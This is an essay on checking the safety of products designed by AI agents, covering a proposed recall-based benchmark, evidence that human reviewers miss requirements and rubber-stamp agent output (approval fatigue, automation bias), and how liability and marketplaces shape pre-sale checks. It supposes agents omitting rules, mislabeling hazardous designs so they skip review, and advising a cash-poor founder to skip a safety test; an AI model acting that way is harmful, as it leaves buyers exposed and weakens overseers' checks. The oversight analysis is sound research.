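Past recalls offer a practical way to measure whether agents find the right rules. Researchers would take products that the CPSC recalled for breaking a federal requirement and rewrite each one as the brief a founder might have given an agent. The agent would then list every rule that the product must meet, and its main score would be:

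Share of violated rules found = violated rules on the agent's list / all violated rules

For the Hultafors caliper, the brief might describe a digital measuring tool for carpenters that costs $25 and runs on a button battery. It wouldn't mention children or the battery door. The agent would earn the point only if its list of standards included the battery rule.

The researchers should use recalls that the CPSC announced after the model's training data ended. Otherwise, the agent might remember the recall instead of working out the rule. It should be able to search the regulations online, as it would in real work, but not the recall notices. A second person should check that no brief hints at the fault.

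An agent could get a perfect score by listing every federal safety rule for every product, so the researchers would also need to measure how many of the listed rules apply, and include some products that few rules cover. Comparing the agent with a simple checklist of the ten most commonly broken rules would also be useful. If the battery rule accounts for 60 of 200 violations, a program that always lists it will find 30% of the violations without using any information about the products.

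The test could include about 200 recalls, judging by the 208 American recalls for broken federal rules in 2025. If each of 200 recalls involved one violated rule and the agent found 190 of them, it would score 95%, and its true rate would probably lie between about 91% and 97%. That is precise enough to distinguish a good agent from a poor one, but not to show that an agent misses fewer than one rule in a hundred.

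The researchers should publish separate results for rules that depend on age, recent amendments and standards behind a paywall, because an agent could have an important weakness in one of these areas and still score well on average. They could also use pairs of briefs that differ by a single sentence, such as "for the living room" and "for a child's bedroom", and count it as an error if the agent returns the same list of standards for both.

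A second part of the test would measure whether the agent applies the rules correctly. The agent would receive the full list of rules and a design. Half the designs would contain the original fault, and the other half would be corrected versions. For example, the same dresser might appear with and without a counterweight at the back. This part would be more expensive because recall notices rarely include drawings, so the researchers might have to buy and measure the products. It would also leave out factory faults.

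Product safety specialists should also complete the answer key before any agent takes the test, because a recall notice names the violations that the CPSC acted on, and the product may have broken other rules. Other specialists should then take the same test for comparison. An agent that scored 85% would be doing better than specialists who scored 70%, but much worse than specialists who scored 99%.

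Even a perfect score would cover only hazards that a federal rule addresses, so it wouldn't show whether an agent could find the flaw in LeMieux's stirrups. The researchers could add recalls that cite no rule, ask the agent to name the hazard, and penalize wrong guesses.

Finally, the researchers could give the same briefs to a single agent, an ordinary team of agents and a team with a safety lead. That would show whether the results from the sepsis experiment hold for agents that design products.

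## Whether human reviewers catch a missing requirement at an agent's pace

An engineer could confirm every rule on an agent's list and still approve a choking hazard, because the list may be missing a rule. For example, an agent might design a bath thermometer shaped like a floating whale, choose a coin cell to power it, and mark each battery rule as passed. According to the brief, parents will use the whale to check the water. But a baby will be sitting in that water and will chew the tail, so the whale probably has to meet the toy rules too, which the agent did not list.

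The case for an engineer's approval assumes that engineers usually notice missing requirements. Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine, baggage screening and software, so they apply to product review only by analogy.

### Trusting a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. Approving the whale without noticing the missing requirement would be an error of omission.

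Some of the clearest numbers are for errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

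References can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without an AI model's help. They resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no citation, but only 35% when it had one. A requirement list is mostly citations. An engineer who looks up the battery rule and finds that it applies to the whale may trust the whole list more, even though one correct entry isn't evidence that the list is complete.

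The same physicians were more accurate overall with the model's help, at 82.6% against 70.8% without it. Other studies are more reassuring about human review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant invented details, and the cardiologists overseeing it caught most of them. But a cardiologist can see an invented heart measurement on the page and question it, while the missing toy rule isn't there to be seen.

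Academic peer review resembles product review in that an expert reads a long, finished-looking document. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. Those reviewers were judging whether a paper deserved publication, though, and an engineer whose only job is to find hazards should do better.

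### Looking for something rare

People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

If engineers behave in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the faults as agents improve. Products would still get safer because fewer faults would be missed in total. A reviewer would miss 35 faults if 1,000 designs contained 500, and 3 if they contained 10. But a company that measured what share of faults its engineers caught when faults were common would overestimate the share they catch once faults are rare.

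*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity did not reliably affect how well they could tell a target from its surroundings. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable difference from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true shift could be smaller. An engineer affected this way might dismiss a doubt about the whale because the last 50 files were fine.

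Some rules also come up much less often than others. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An engineer who sees coin cells every day will probably remember the battery rule, but may miss the laser rule, which might matter twice a year.

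These search tasks differ greatly from product review. A typical search lasts seconds, and the target is somewhere on the screen. The engineer has hours and can use a checklist, but has to notice a requirement that isn't in the document. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute many of the misses to drifting attention, which is also a familiar problem for people who read forty similar documents in a week.

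### Approving an agent's work

The largest study of people who supervise AI agents appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company replaced most of its coding agent's requests for permission with an automated check. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the result. It paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session, one of the requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

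*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for, and they had no project of their own at stake. A permission request also takes seconds to answer, while a design review takes hours. So the study is better evidence about a founder clicking through an agent's approval screens than about an engineer reviewing a drawing.

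Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study, *Looks Fine to Me*, that is closer to an engineer's review. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

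Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the automatic checks, but often it couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it. An engineer could likewise spend an afternoon carefully checking the whale's battery door and never think about the tail.

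Programming skill made some difference. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents didn't help. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

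The participants were not accountable professionals, and some thought that little was at stake, so an engineer might well beat 39%. But the tasks were easier than product review in an important way, because each came with a written list of everything the code had to do, while the list given to the engineer looking at the whale is missing a rule.

### Two hundred designs a week

A company that runs design agents for many small sellers might want to release 200 designs in a week. If an engineer needs three hours for each, the work takes:

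200 × 3 = 600 hours

That is 15 engineers working 40 hours each and doing nothing else. At $150 an hour, it costs $90,000 a week. If the company employs one engineer instead, each design gets:

40 × 60 / 200 = 12 minutes

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Still, they needed nearly 11 minutes for one short function with its requirements written out. Twelve minutes for a whole product would be enough to read the agent's summary and sign, but probably not to check the design against its requirements.

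The obvious answer is to sort the designs by hazard. If 15% of them contain a battery, a magnet or a heating element, or are for children, and only those get a full review, the load is:

200 × 0.15 × 3 = 90 hours

Two engineers and a part-timer could do that for $13,500 a week. The other 170 designs would go through only automated checks, which is probably fine for a product like a tote bag.

But whether an engineer sees a design now depends on its label. A program can find the batteries, magnets and heating elements in the parts list without relying on the agent's description, but it can't tell from that list whether the product is for a child. A cheaper version of the whale might use a color-changing strip instead of electronics, which leaves only plastic and ink on the parts list. If the agent labels it a bathroom accessory for adults, it will skip the engineer's review, as the tote bags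 do.

The cost of such mistakes depends on how often they happen. Assume that a full review misses 20% of the faults in hazardous designs and that the automated checks would find none of the rest. If the agent mislabels a share *m* of the hazardous designs, and faults are equally common in all of them, then:

Share of faults missed = *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.2

| Hazardous designs mislabeled | Full reviews a week | Hours of review | Faults missed |
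|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 | 20% |
| 10% | 27 | 81 | 28% |
| 30% | 21 | 63 | 44% |
| 50% | 15 | 45 | 60% |

The reviewers' workload falls as the agent's sorting gets worse, so a manager who tracks only review hours would think the process was improving. Better engineers can't make up for bad sorting, because they never see the mislabeled designs. If the agent labels 30% of the hazardous designs as safe, even a perfect reviewer misses 30% of the faults.

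An engineer could check a random sample of the labels. At the 10% rate, the 173 designs that get no full review each week include three hazardous ones. Checking the labels on ten of the 173, at 15 minutes each, takes 2.5 hours and has about a 16% chance of finding at least one of the three. That is too slow to stop a particular hazardous design, such as the whale, but over a few months it would show roughly how often the agent mislabels products. In the meantime, the company could send a design for full review whenever its pictures or sales copy suggest that it is for a child, whatever the label says.

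### When two checks use the same list

A company might hope to make up for weak checks by having more of them. If a program and an engineer each miss 20% of faults, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, the share that gets past both is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

That calculation fails if both of them work from the agent's requirement list. Take 100 faults, ten of which break a rule that isn't on the list, so both checks miss those ten. To miss 20 in all, each check must also miss ten of the other 90, or one in nine. If those misses are independent, the number that gets past both is:

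10 + 90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11

About 11% of the faults get through, nearly three times the result of the simple calculation. If every miss were due to the list, 20% would get through and the second check would add nothing. A laboratory that ran only the tests on the list would also miss the whale's loose tail.

Reviewers can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. For half the questions, the employees saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions, with a green check mark beside each requirement the agent reported meeting. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a check mark if the agent wrongly reported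 meeting it.

Participants were right 77% of the time with the checklist and 73% without it, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. One participant, explaining why they trusted an answer, mentioned that the listed requirements made sense, which would also be true of the whale's requirements.

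Adding a second engineer may help less than it seems. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports Wolfe and colleagues' finding that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Later research on paired searchers has had mixed results. *Errors in visual search* suggests a possible reason: people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but are more likely to miss the same hard-to-see targets every time. If so, a second engineer would help more with a wrong dimension that the first overlooked while tired than with a rule neither has heard of. Pairing the furniture engineer with someone who knows children's products would probably help more than adding a second furniture engineer.

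### What might help reviewers

The most direct remedy for a shared list is to have the engineer write their own before seeing the agent's. For the whale, the engineer would work from the brief, the drawing and the sales pictures, and a program would compare the two lists. If the engineer has written "toy" and the agent hasn't, somebody must settle the difference before the order goes out. At 20 minutes a design, this adds ten hours a week for the 30 hazardous products.

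The evidence for having engineers list requirements before they see the agent's list is encouraging but indirect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI system's mistaken recommendations if they have to decide before seeing them. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came as a first or a second opinion, so the order may not always matter much. It seems likely to matter more for a requirement list, because an engineer who starts from the agent's list has no particular reason to think beyond it. An engineer who writes a list first may also miss requirements, but is less likely to miss the same ones as the agent.

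Planting faults in designs would show how many the engineer catches. Airports in many countries already do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners who miss too many must retrain. A company could slip in two designs a week with a rule deleted from the list, as long as the release tool can never send those files to a factory. Reviewing the two designs would take six hours. After ten weeks, an engineer who had found 12 of the 20 faults would have a measured catch rate of 60%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

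Planted faults may also improve detection, but only of similar faults. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters and mixed in extra trials that always contained one, with feedback after each. In an experiment with 32 students, the share of real targets they found rose from 68% to 76%. In another, students looked for two letters, and some of them saw only one of the two in the extra trials. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If a company planted only missing battery rules, its engineers would therefore probably get better at catching those but not other missing requirements.

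Chen and Howe found that planted targets led people to report more real targets but also to raise more false alarms. In product review, a false alarm usually takes an hour and an awkward email to resolve, which is reasonable if the review catches a missing requirement. It would be less reasonable if false alarms led founders to ignore the engineer.

A limit on volume would stop one engineer from signing 200 designs in a week. If each review takes three hours, an engineer has time for 13 in a 40-hour week, so the release tool could refuse a fourteenth signature. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up, which supports some kind of limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. However, extra time doesn't guarantee a better search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence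 visual search performance* notes that when Wolfe's group forced people to respond more slowly, they didn't get better at detecting rare targets. A limit would give the engineer time to write a list or try an unusual test, but wouldn't ensure that they do.

An engineer who spots the missing toy rule may still not act on it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants recognized a silent defect through their own tests in 30 cases, but didn't fix it in four of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeling data with an AI system's help were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort.

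Refusing a design should therefore be at least as easy as approving it. If approval takes one click but refusal takes a form, a call to the founder and an argument about the launch date, some engineers will find reasons to approve. The order could stay blocked until the engineer signs, and the engineer's pay shouldn't depend on signing. If the engineer can only advise, the founder might order the 500 whales even after the engineer has found the missing rule and explained it clearly. None of these experiments compared reviewers who could stop an order with reviewers who could only advise against it, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

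## Whether liability after a sale leads to checks before it

A founder who can overrule the engineer might listen more carefully if an injury would be expensive. Some economists and lawyers would rely on this incentive. They argue that a business that has to pay for the harm its products do will pay for every check that costs less than the harm it prevents, so nobody needs to tell it where in the pipeline to put one.

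### The case for lawsuits and recalls

Suppose an agent designs a scarf with heating wires and a rechargeable lithium battery, and the founder orders 500. A regulator writing a rule for heated clothing has to guess what sellers will make, but the founder can look at this scarf and its battery and decide whether it needs a laboratory test, an engineer or a different battery.

Liability also covers hazards that no rule mentions. A business that has met every regulation can usually still lose a lawsuit, so it has a reason to look for hazards beyond those the regulations cover. Lawsuits are sometimes the main legal pressure left, because injured people can still sue when a proposed safety rule is dropped. In August 2025, for example, the CPSC withdrew a proposed standard for table saws that it had expected to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, according to the National Consumers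 League (2026).

The other attraction of liability is that harmless designs go straight to the factory, with no money spent on reviewing them. Suppose agents produce 1,000 designs, and ten are dangerous enough to cause $20,000 of harm each on average. If an engineer reviews every design for $1,200, the price of the folding stool's review, the reviews cost $1.2 million and prevent at most $200,000 of harm. Sorting the designs by hazard would lower the cost, but somebody has to do the sorting, and a founder selling tote bags may still have to prove that they are low-hazard.

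Agents could make liability lead to safety checks more reliably than it does now. People tend to avoid thinking about unpleasant possibilities, but an agent can include expected injury claims in a product's costs, along with freight and packaging. If the expected claims exceed the price of a test, an agent told to maximize profit should order the test even if no law requires it.

### Shavell's four factors

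In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared making people pay for accidents with regulating their behavior beforehand. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

The main advantage of liability is that it draws on what people privately know about their own risks. Someone cutting down a tree in their own backyard knows far more than any official about where it might land. But a founder who runs agents may know unusually little about the product. They may never have opened the drawing, and the sales data and reviews that the agent worked from don't reveal rare injuries. The CPSC can see injury reports from 20 sellers of nearly the same scarf. It knows more than the founder about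 familiar dangers such as lithium batteries, but nothing about a feature that one agent invented last week.

Liability is less likely to lead to checks when a company couldn't pay for the harm its products might cause. A one-person company can sell thousands of dollars' worth of goods while keeping almost nothing in the bank. If one of its scarves catches fire and burns down an apartment, the victims can recover no more from the company than it has. They may be able to sue the founder personally for carelessness, but that would worry a founder who owns a house more than one who rents a room.

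The founder may also never be sued. The Pennsylvania woman who lost the sight in one eye could not find the business that had sold her the dog collar. Other harms are hard to trace to a product. A fire may destroy the scarf that started it, and a child's exposure to lead does not show which toy caused it.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts and lawyers get involved only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator also has to inspect goods that would never have hurt anyone. If a cheap precaution removes a danger completely, the threat of a lawsuit can prevent the harm without any lawsuit taking place.

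These factors might well favor liability for an established company with a reputation, money and long experience with its own products, but only the administrative cost clearly favors it for the founder with the scarf.

### A $5,000 test

Suppose there is a 2% chance that one of the 500 scarves will start a fire that does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is:

0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

A $5,000 laboratory test would reveal the bad battery, and the founder could replace it at no extra cost. Everyone taken together would be $15,000 better off if the founder bought the test.

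But the founder's company has only $2,000. Without the test, its expected loss from a lawsuit is:

0.02 × $2,000 = $40

Spending $5,000 to save $40 makes no sense for the company, and it doesn't have the $5,000. Even if the fire were certain, the company would lose only $2,000, so it would still do better to skip the test. A well-informed agent that calculated this correctly would advise the founder not to buy the test.

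Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the general formula. A business facing only the threat of a lawsuit chooses the amount of care, *x*, that makes this sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident after the business spends *x* on care, *q* is the chance that a victim sues, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the business owns. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y*, since the business can't pay more than it owns. The level of care that is best for society instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two expressions are equal only when a suit is certain and the business can pay in full.

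For the scarf, the formula gives:

| Seller | Assets | Chance of a suit after a fire | Expected payment without the test | Worth buying the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large retailer | Over $1 million | 100% | $20,000 | Yes |
| Large retailer | Over $1 million | 20% | $4,000 | No |
| Small company | $300,000 | 100% | $6,000 | Yes, just |
| Founder | $2,000 | 100% | $40 | No |

The large retailer stops buying the test once the chance of a suit falls below 25%, so deep pockets alone are not enough.

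Regulation doesn't depend on a seller's assets, as long as officials can enforce it. But the regulator can't see how dangerous each business is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's numerical example, a business might cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best single rule requires every business to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safer ones and too little for the more dangerous ones.

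Shavell therefore considers using both methods together:

| Assets and chance of a suit | Better method if used alone | Best required spending if used together |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, the required minimum can be lower because the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous businesses to do more than the minimum. In the bottom row, the threat is too weak to affect any business, so safety depends entirely on the required minimum. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, but a founder with $2,000 would fall far below the bottom row.

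This complicates the argument about burdens on small firms, because exempting the smallest sellers from checks would exempt the people whom lawsuits influence least. The argument does hold for very small batches. If the founder ordered 50 scarves instead of 500, the expected harm would be about $2,000, and a $5,000 test would cost more than it saved no matter who paid. A cheaper check, or one test shared by several sellers of the same scarf, would make more sense.

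### Doubts about product liability

Lawsuits may be an inefficient way to make products safer, even when sellers can pay damages. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) concluded in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that the costs of product liability probably outweigh its benefits for many widely sold products, such as cars and drugs.

The argument depends on counting only what liability adds to market pressure and regulation. Even if nobody could sue, a carmaker whose cars catch fire would lose customers and would still have to follow safety regulations. Researchers had studied several widely sold products, and liability brought no measurable improvement in the safety of any of them. Health insurance and public programs often cover some of a victim's losses already, so compensation through liability is partly a duplicate. For every dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more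 than a dollar on legal costs.

Liability can also discourage inventions that would improve safety. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* points out that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones. If courts are more suspicious of new risks, a company may hold back an invention even when it is safer overall.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), two law professors, replied that a few studies were far too little evidence for such a sweeping conclusion. They also argued that product liability gives injured people the power to hold a business to account, which is valuable in itself. Polinsky and Shavell had deliberately left fairness out of their analysis, as economists usually do. They stood by their skepticism in a further reply.

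The failure to measure a safety gain is limited evidence against liability, because carmakers already faced heavy regulation and close public attention, so any extra effect of lawsuits would be hard to detect. The critics' disagreement matters less for the scarf, because Polinsky and Shavell limit their conclusion to products for which regulation and market pressure are strong. They think liability is more likely to be worthwhile for products that few people buy.

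That describes most of what a one-person business would sell. Newspapers don't report on a batch of 500 scarves, few buyers know the brand, and the founder can relaunch under another name. Lawsuits could do the most good for this kind of product because so little else disciplines the seller, but they are also least likely to work here because the seller has little money.

### What a recall costs the seller

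A recall could fill part of the gap, because the CPSC can ask for one before any victim has found a lawyer, but it usually needs the seller's cooperation. There were 422 recalls in 2025. Mays calculates that there would have been 541 if every company named in a safety warning had agreed to one. In the other 119 cases (22% of the 541), the public got a warning instead. Buyers who read a warning may throw the product away, but nobody has promised them a refund.

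The CPSC also relies on safety data that companies must submit, according to the desk reference published by Mondaq. A business must report a possible substantial hazard immediately, which the agency's rules define as within 24 hours of getting the information. If the business isn't sure, it can normally take up to ten working days to investigate.

Agents complicate this duty. Suppose a customer writes that the scarf's battery got too hot to touch, and an AI customer service agent apologizes and sends a replacement. The rules count time from when the information reaches an employee who could be expected to understand its significance, and they allow about five days for it to reach the chief executive. An agent isn't an employee, but the rules also treat a business as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care, so the founder probably can't avoid the duty by never reading the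 messages. The sensible arrangement is for the agent to pass on any mention of heat, smoke, choking or injury at once.

Most buyers may do nothing when a product is recalled. The published figures differ widely because they measure different things. Williams (2018), a CPSC compliance officer, gives the highest figure in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*. Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality Report* (2024) covers children's products, and WSB-TV reported its overall result. The consumer group PIRG cites the lowest figure in the Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024).

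| Share corrected | What the figure covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 865 cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016 | Includes goods that makers, distributors and shops still had |
| 22% | Children's products recalled in 2022 | Only 34 of the 96 records requests produced enough data |
| 6% to 10% | Recalled products in general | An estimate, not a count |

The 65% is a poor measure of what buyers do. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 scarves, of which 600 are still in a warehouse. If it destroys those and 50 of the 400 buyers respond, the correction rate is 65%, although only one buyer in eight responded.

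The lower figures may be too pessimistic. GAO points out that a person who throws away a $10 toy without asking for a refund has removed the hazard but doesn't appear in the count. Kids In Danger's estimate that about 78% of the recalled children's products are still in homes or childcare facilities is therefore probably too high. At the workshop that Williams describes, a speaker in CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) asked whether the number of injuries after a recall matters more than the number of people who respond. It probably does, but it is harder to measure. Even the basic records are incomplete. For recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020, GAO found that only 61% of companies had submitted more than three-quarters of their required monthly progress reports.

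A low response rate leaves people with dangerous products and makes recalls cheap for the seller. If the founder has sold all 500 scarves for $36 each, refunding every buyer would cost $18,000. Refunds would cost only $1,800 if 10% of buyers responded and $3,960 if 22% did, both less than the $5,000 test. Even a founder who was certain of a recall could save money by skipping the test and paying the refunds.

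Williams reports that recalls work best when the company contacts buyers directly. A marketplace that emails every buyer would therefore get more scarves out of use and make the recall expensive enough for the seller to want to avoid it. If Amazon automatically credited all 500 buyers and charged the founder, the founder would owe the full $18,000, but a founder with $2,000 still couldn't pay it.

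### The size of the CPSC

How likely a seller is to face any of this depends on the CPSC, which oversees more than 15,000 types of product, according to Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety*. Its funding is nearly $151 million a year. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports that the agency asked for only $135 million and 459 staff for fiscal year 2027. It had 569 staff in fiscal year 2023, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). With 459, it would have about one employee, including managers and accountants, for every 33 types of product.

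The CPSC has also been short of commissioners. For about a year from August 2025, Peter Feldman ran the agency as its only commissioner, using powers that he and a departing colleague had voted to delegate. It regained a quorum in September 2026, when two more commissioners were sworn in. In CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), Feldman described the agency's enforcement results as unprecedented.

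A smaller staff produced a record number of recalls, which supports Feldman up to a point. Mays also notes that half as many units were recalled in 2025 as in 2024, and suggests that the CPSC may be catching products before they spread. But a founder deciding whether to skip a test would care about how many dangerous products the agency never noticed, and a count of recalls doesn't show that.

### What marketplaces ask for

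A large marketplace doesn't have the founder's weaknesses, so if courts made it pay for injuries, it would have good reason, according to Shavell's formula, to check products before they go on sale.

Suppose Amazon had to cover the scarf's $20,000 of expected harm. Its 15% commission on $18,000 of sales would be $2,700, so it would want to see proof that the scarf was safe or else refuse to list it. Amazon would be unlikely to study each founder's design, and would instead ask everyone who sells heated clothing for the same laboratory report, much as a regulator sets one standard for everybody. Holding a company that can pay liable would then create a compulsory check for small businesses, which supporters of liability hoped to avoid, although the marketplace could change its check faster than a legislature could.

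Some checks like this already exist. Amazon can ask for a Children's Product Certificate, a laboratory report and photographs of the product and its warnings before it allows a toy to be sold. Since 2024, it has used outside testing organizations to verify that dietary supplements comply with its requirements. This is a stronger check than an uploaded PDF because a seller can't as easily submit another product's report.

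It is harder to show that liability caused these checks. In December 2015, after hoverboards had caught fire in people's homes, Amazon told sellers to prove that their boards met battery and charger standards. This added a check before the sale, but bad publicity may have mattered as much as the fear of lawsuits. In 2021, a year after the California ruling on the exploding laptop battery, Amazon said it would pay injury claims of up to $1,000 itself, and it began enforcing a requirement that larger sellers carry liability insurance. The timing suggests that Amazon was responding to the courts.

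Insurance helps the person whose apartment burns down, because the insurer can pay when the founder can't. It leads to a safer scarf only if the insurer asks about the battery and charges more for an untested one. If every seller of clothing pays the same premium, insurance gives the founder no added reason to buy the test. Amazon's insurance requirement also generally applies only to sellers who take more than $10,000 in a month. A founder who sells $18,000 of scarves evenly over three winter months would stay below that threshold.

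Marketplaces' claims about their own checks are hard to evaluate. In 2019, Amazon said it had spent more than $400 million the previous year on protecting its store and had blocked more than three billion suspect listings. That count includes many kinds of abuse, not only dangerous products, and doesn't show how many such listings Amazon missed.

Outsiders have measured some of what it missed. In August 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* reported finding 4,152 products on Amazon's site that were declared unsafe by federal agencies, banned by regulators or deceptively labeled. The newspaper sent ten children's products bought there to a laboratory, and four failed tests based on federal safety standards. In 2020, European consumer groups published tests of 250 products from marketplaces including Amazon, AliExpress, eBay and Wish, and 66% failed.

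In such tests, Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, found safety defects in about three-quarters of the toys it bought in 2020 and 80% in 2024. Its members compete with the sellers of those toys. The buyers in all these tests also tended to choose products that looked suspicious, so the failure rates don't apply to marketplaces as a whole. The two toy tests covered different sites, so they can't show whether checks got worse, but they give no sign of a large improvement.

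In fiscal year 2024 the CPSC got more than 53,000 recalled or banned products taken off online sale, according to the National Consumers League. Yet these should be the easiest products for a marketplace to block, since their names are on a public list and selling a recalled product is illegal.

No published study seems to have compared random purchases of the same kinds of product from before and after a marketplace began asking for safety documents. A consumer group could compare two marketplaces fairly cheaply by buying 100 random products with coin batteries from one that asks for a test report and 100 from one that doesn't, then trying to open each battery door by hand. The November 2026 judgment on Amazon's recall duties is a reason to start soon, while researchers can still record what the checks were like before marketplaces had time to respond to it.
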